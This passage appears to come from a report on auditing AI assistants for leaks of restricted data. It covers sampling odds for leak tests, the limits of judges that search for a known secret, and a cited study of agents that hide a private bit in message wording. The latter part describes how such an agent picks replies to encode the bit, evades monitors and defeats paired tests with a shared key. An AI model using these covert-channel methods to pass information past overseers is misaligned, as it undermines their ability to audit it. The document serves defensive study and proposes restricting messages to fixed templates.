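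With the full results in hand, they could calculate how a smaller test would have done. If 256 of the 4,096 prompts are chosen at random, the test misses every leak in an expected 41.06% of the 30 leaking cases. In 13 of the 30, no more than seven prompts leaked, and those cases account for most of the misses. If w prompts leak, the probability of missing them all is

C(4096 − w, 256) / C(4096, 256),

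where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

| Leaking prompts among the 4,096 | Probability that 256 random prompts miss them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% |
| 7 | 63.6% |
| 46 | 5.1% |

The last row shows why 256 clean results cannot rule out 46 leaking prompts at 95% confidence. If only one prompt leaked, the tester would need to try 3,892 of the 4,096 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

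Choosing prompts selectively instead of at random helped less than one might expect. One method favoured prompts similar to those that had already leaked, so it had nothing to guide its choices until it found a first leak. With 256 prompts, it found about 28% of all leaking prompts, compared with 6.25% for random choice, but it still found no leaks in about 43% of the cases that had them.

Even a complete test applies only to the prompts and conditions it covered. In one of the 48 combinations, a prompt revealed the secret when the server handled prompts in groups of eight, but none did when it handled them one at a time. A separate automated search, which could write its own prompts, also recovered the secret in that combination. The company should therefore test under the server conditions it will use in production.

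### Why looking for a known secret is a narrower test

The judge in these experiments searches for the complete secret, including in text encoded in base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits. It counts outputs that depend on the secret in any other way as clean. These include notes with the archiving sentence, no matter how much the sentence's frequency depends on the list. A better judge could detect paraphrases, but it would still examine one output at a time, which is not enough to establish noninterference.

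The judge can also raise a false alarm. If an employee types the secret into her prompt and the assistant repeats it, the judge flags the reply, even though the reply may not depend on the restricted data. Feng and Stiller therefore excluded prompts containing the secret from their complete tests.

Certifying noninterference over all prompts is no easier in general, because the puzzle construction also applies here. If a model is given one of two secrets and outputs it only if the prompt solves the puzzle, the model satisfies noninterference exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

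### Message logs without the matching secrets

Studying the messages an assistant has already sent can't replace test runs. Suppose the directors add a project to the closure list in half of all weeks, at random. One assistant tosses a coin to choose between "Hello all" and "Good morning", while another writes "Hello all" in weeks when the directors have added a project and "Good morning" in other weeks. Both logs look like a series of coin tosses, but the second assistant tells staff every week whether the list has grown.

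Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* that this problem is general. In their example, an agent reads an incident report and sends it along one of 16 routes, with a message containing the route and one extra bit. The message reveals 4 bits about the report, all needed for the task, if the extra bit is random, and 5 if it copies a private bit. An auditor who knows every message, every action the recipient takes and the correct route for every report still can't tell whether the extra bit is random or copied. The auditor can settle the question from such a log only if each route allows only one possible message or only one possible state of the remaining private data.

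An auditor who also knows the private bit behind each message can tell from a single message and its bit which of the two agents sent the message, with probability 3/4. An innocent agent's messages would match the private bit in ten out of ten pairs with probability 1 in 1,024.

The company could therefore store the closure list alongside each note, in a log that only people with clearance may read. But these records can still mislead, because if people leave Heron before it closes, the directory changes at about the same time as the list, and the assistant may be basing its notes on the directory. The notes would then correlate strongly with the list even though the assistant never used the list. A paired test separates the two explanations by changing the list while keeping the directory the same.

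Pandey and colleagues also built a leaking agent from a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The agent writes up to 16 ordinary replies and sends the first one that produces the private bit under a fixed public calculation. The recipient recovered the bit from all 8,192 test messages. The agent still chose the correct route 98.60% of the time, compared with 98.90% for an honest agent. Monitors that looked for unusual messages did no better than chance. A monitor designed for this trick did somewhat better than chance on single messages and well on groups of 16, but it fell close to chance when the researchers changed the agent to preserve the usual distribution of messages.

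A leak like this requires control over how the agent selects its replies, so it is more likely to come from compromised software than from an accident of training. If the agent and the recipient also share a secret random key, even paired runs can miss the leak, because each message has the same distribution whatever the private bit is. Only someone with the key can decode the bit. To catch the leak, the tester would have to include the key in what the reader observes.

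Pandey and colleagues propose restricting the message. Ordinary code reads the route from the agent's reply and sends only that, in a standard form. The recipient acts exactly as before, and the agent's choice of wording can no longer carry information. Wrongly chosen routes can still leak some, but the number of bits is at most twice the error rate for a private bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In their test this came to 0.028 bits per message, and the limit holds even if the agent and the recipient share a key. The company could do the same with the weekly note by having the assistant pick out the names of new colleagues and using a fixed template for every other word.
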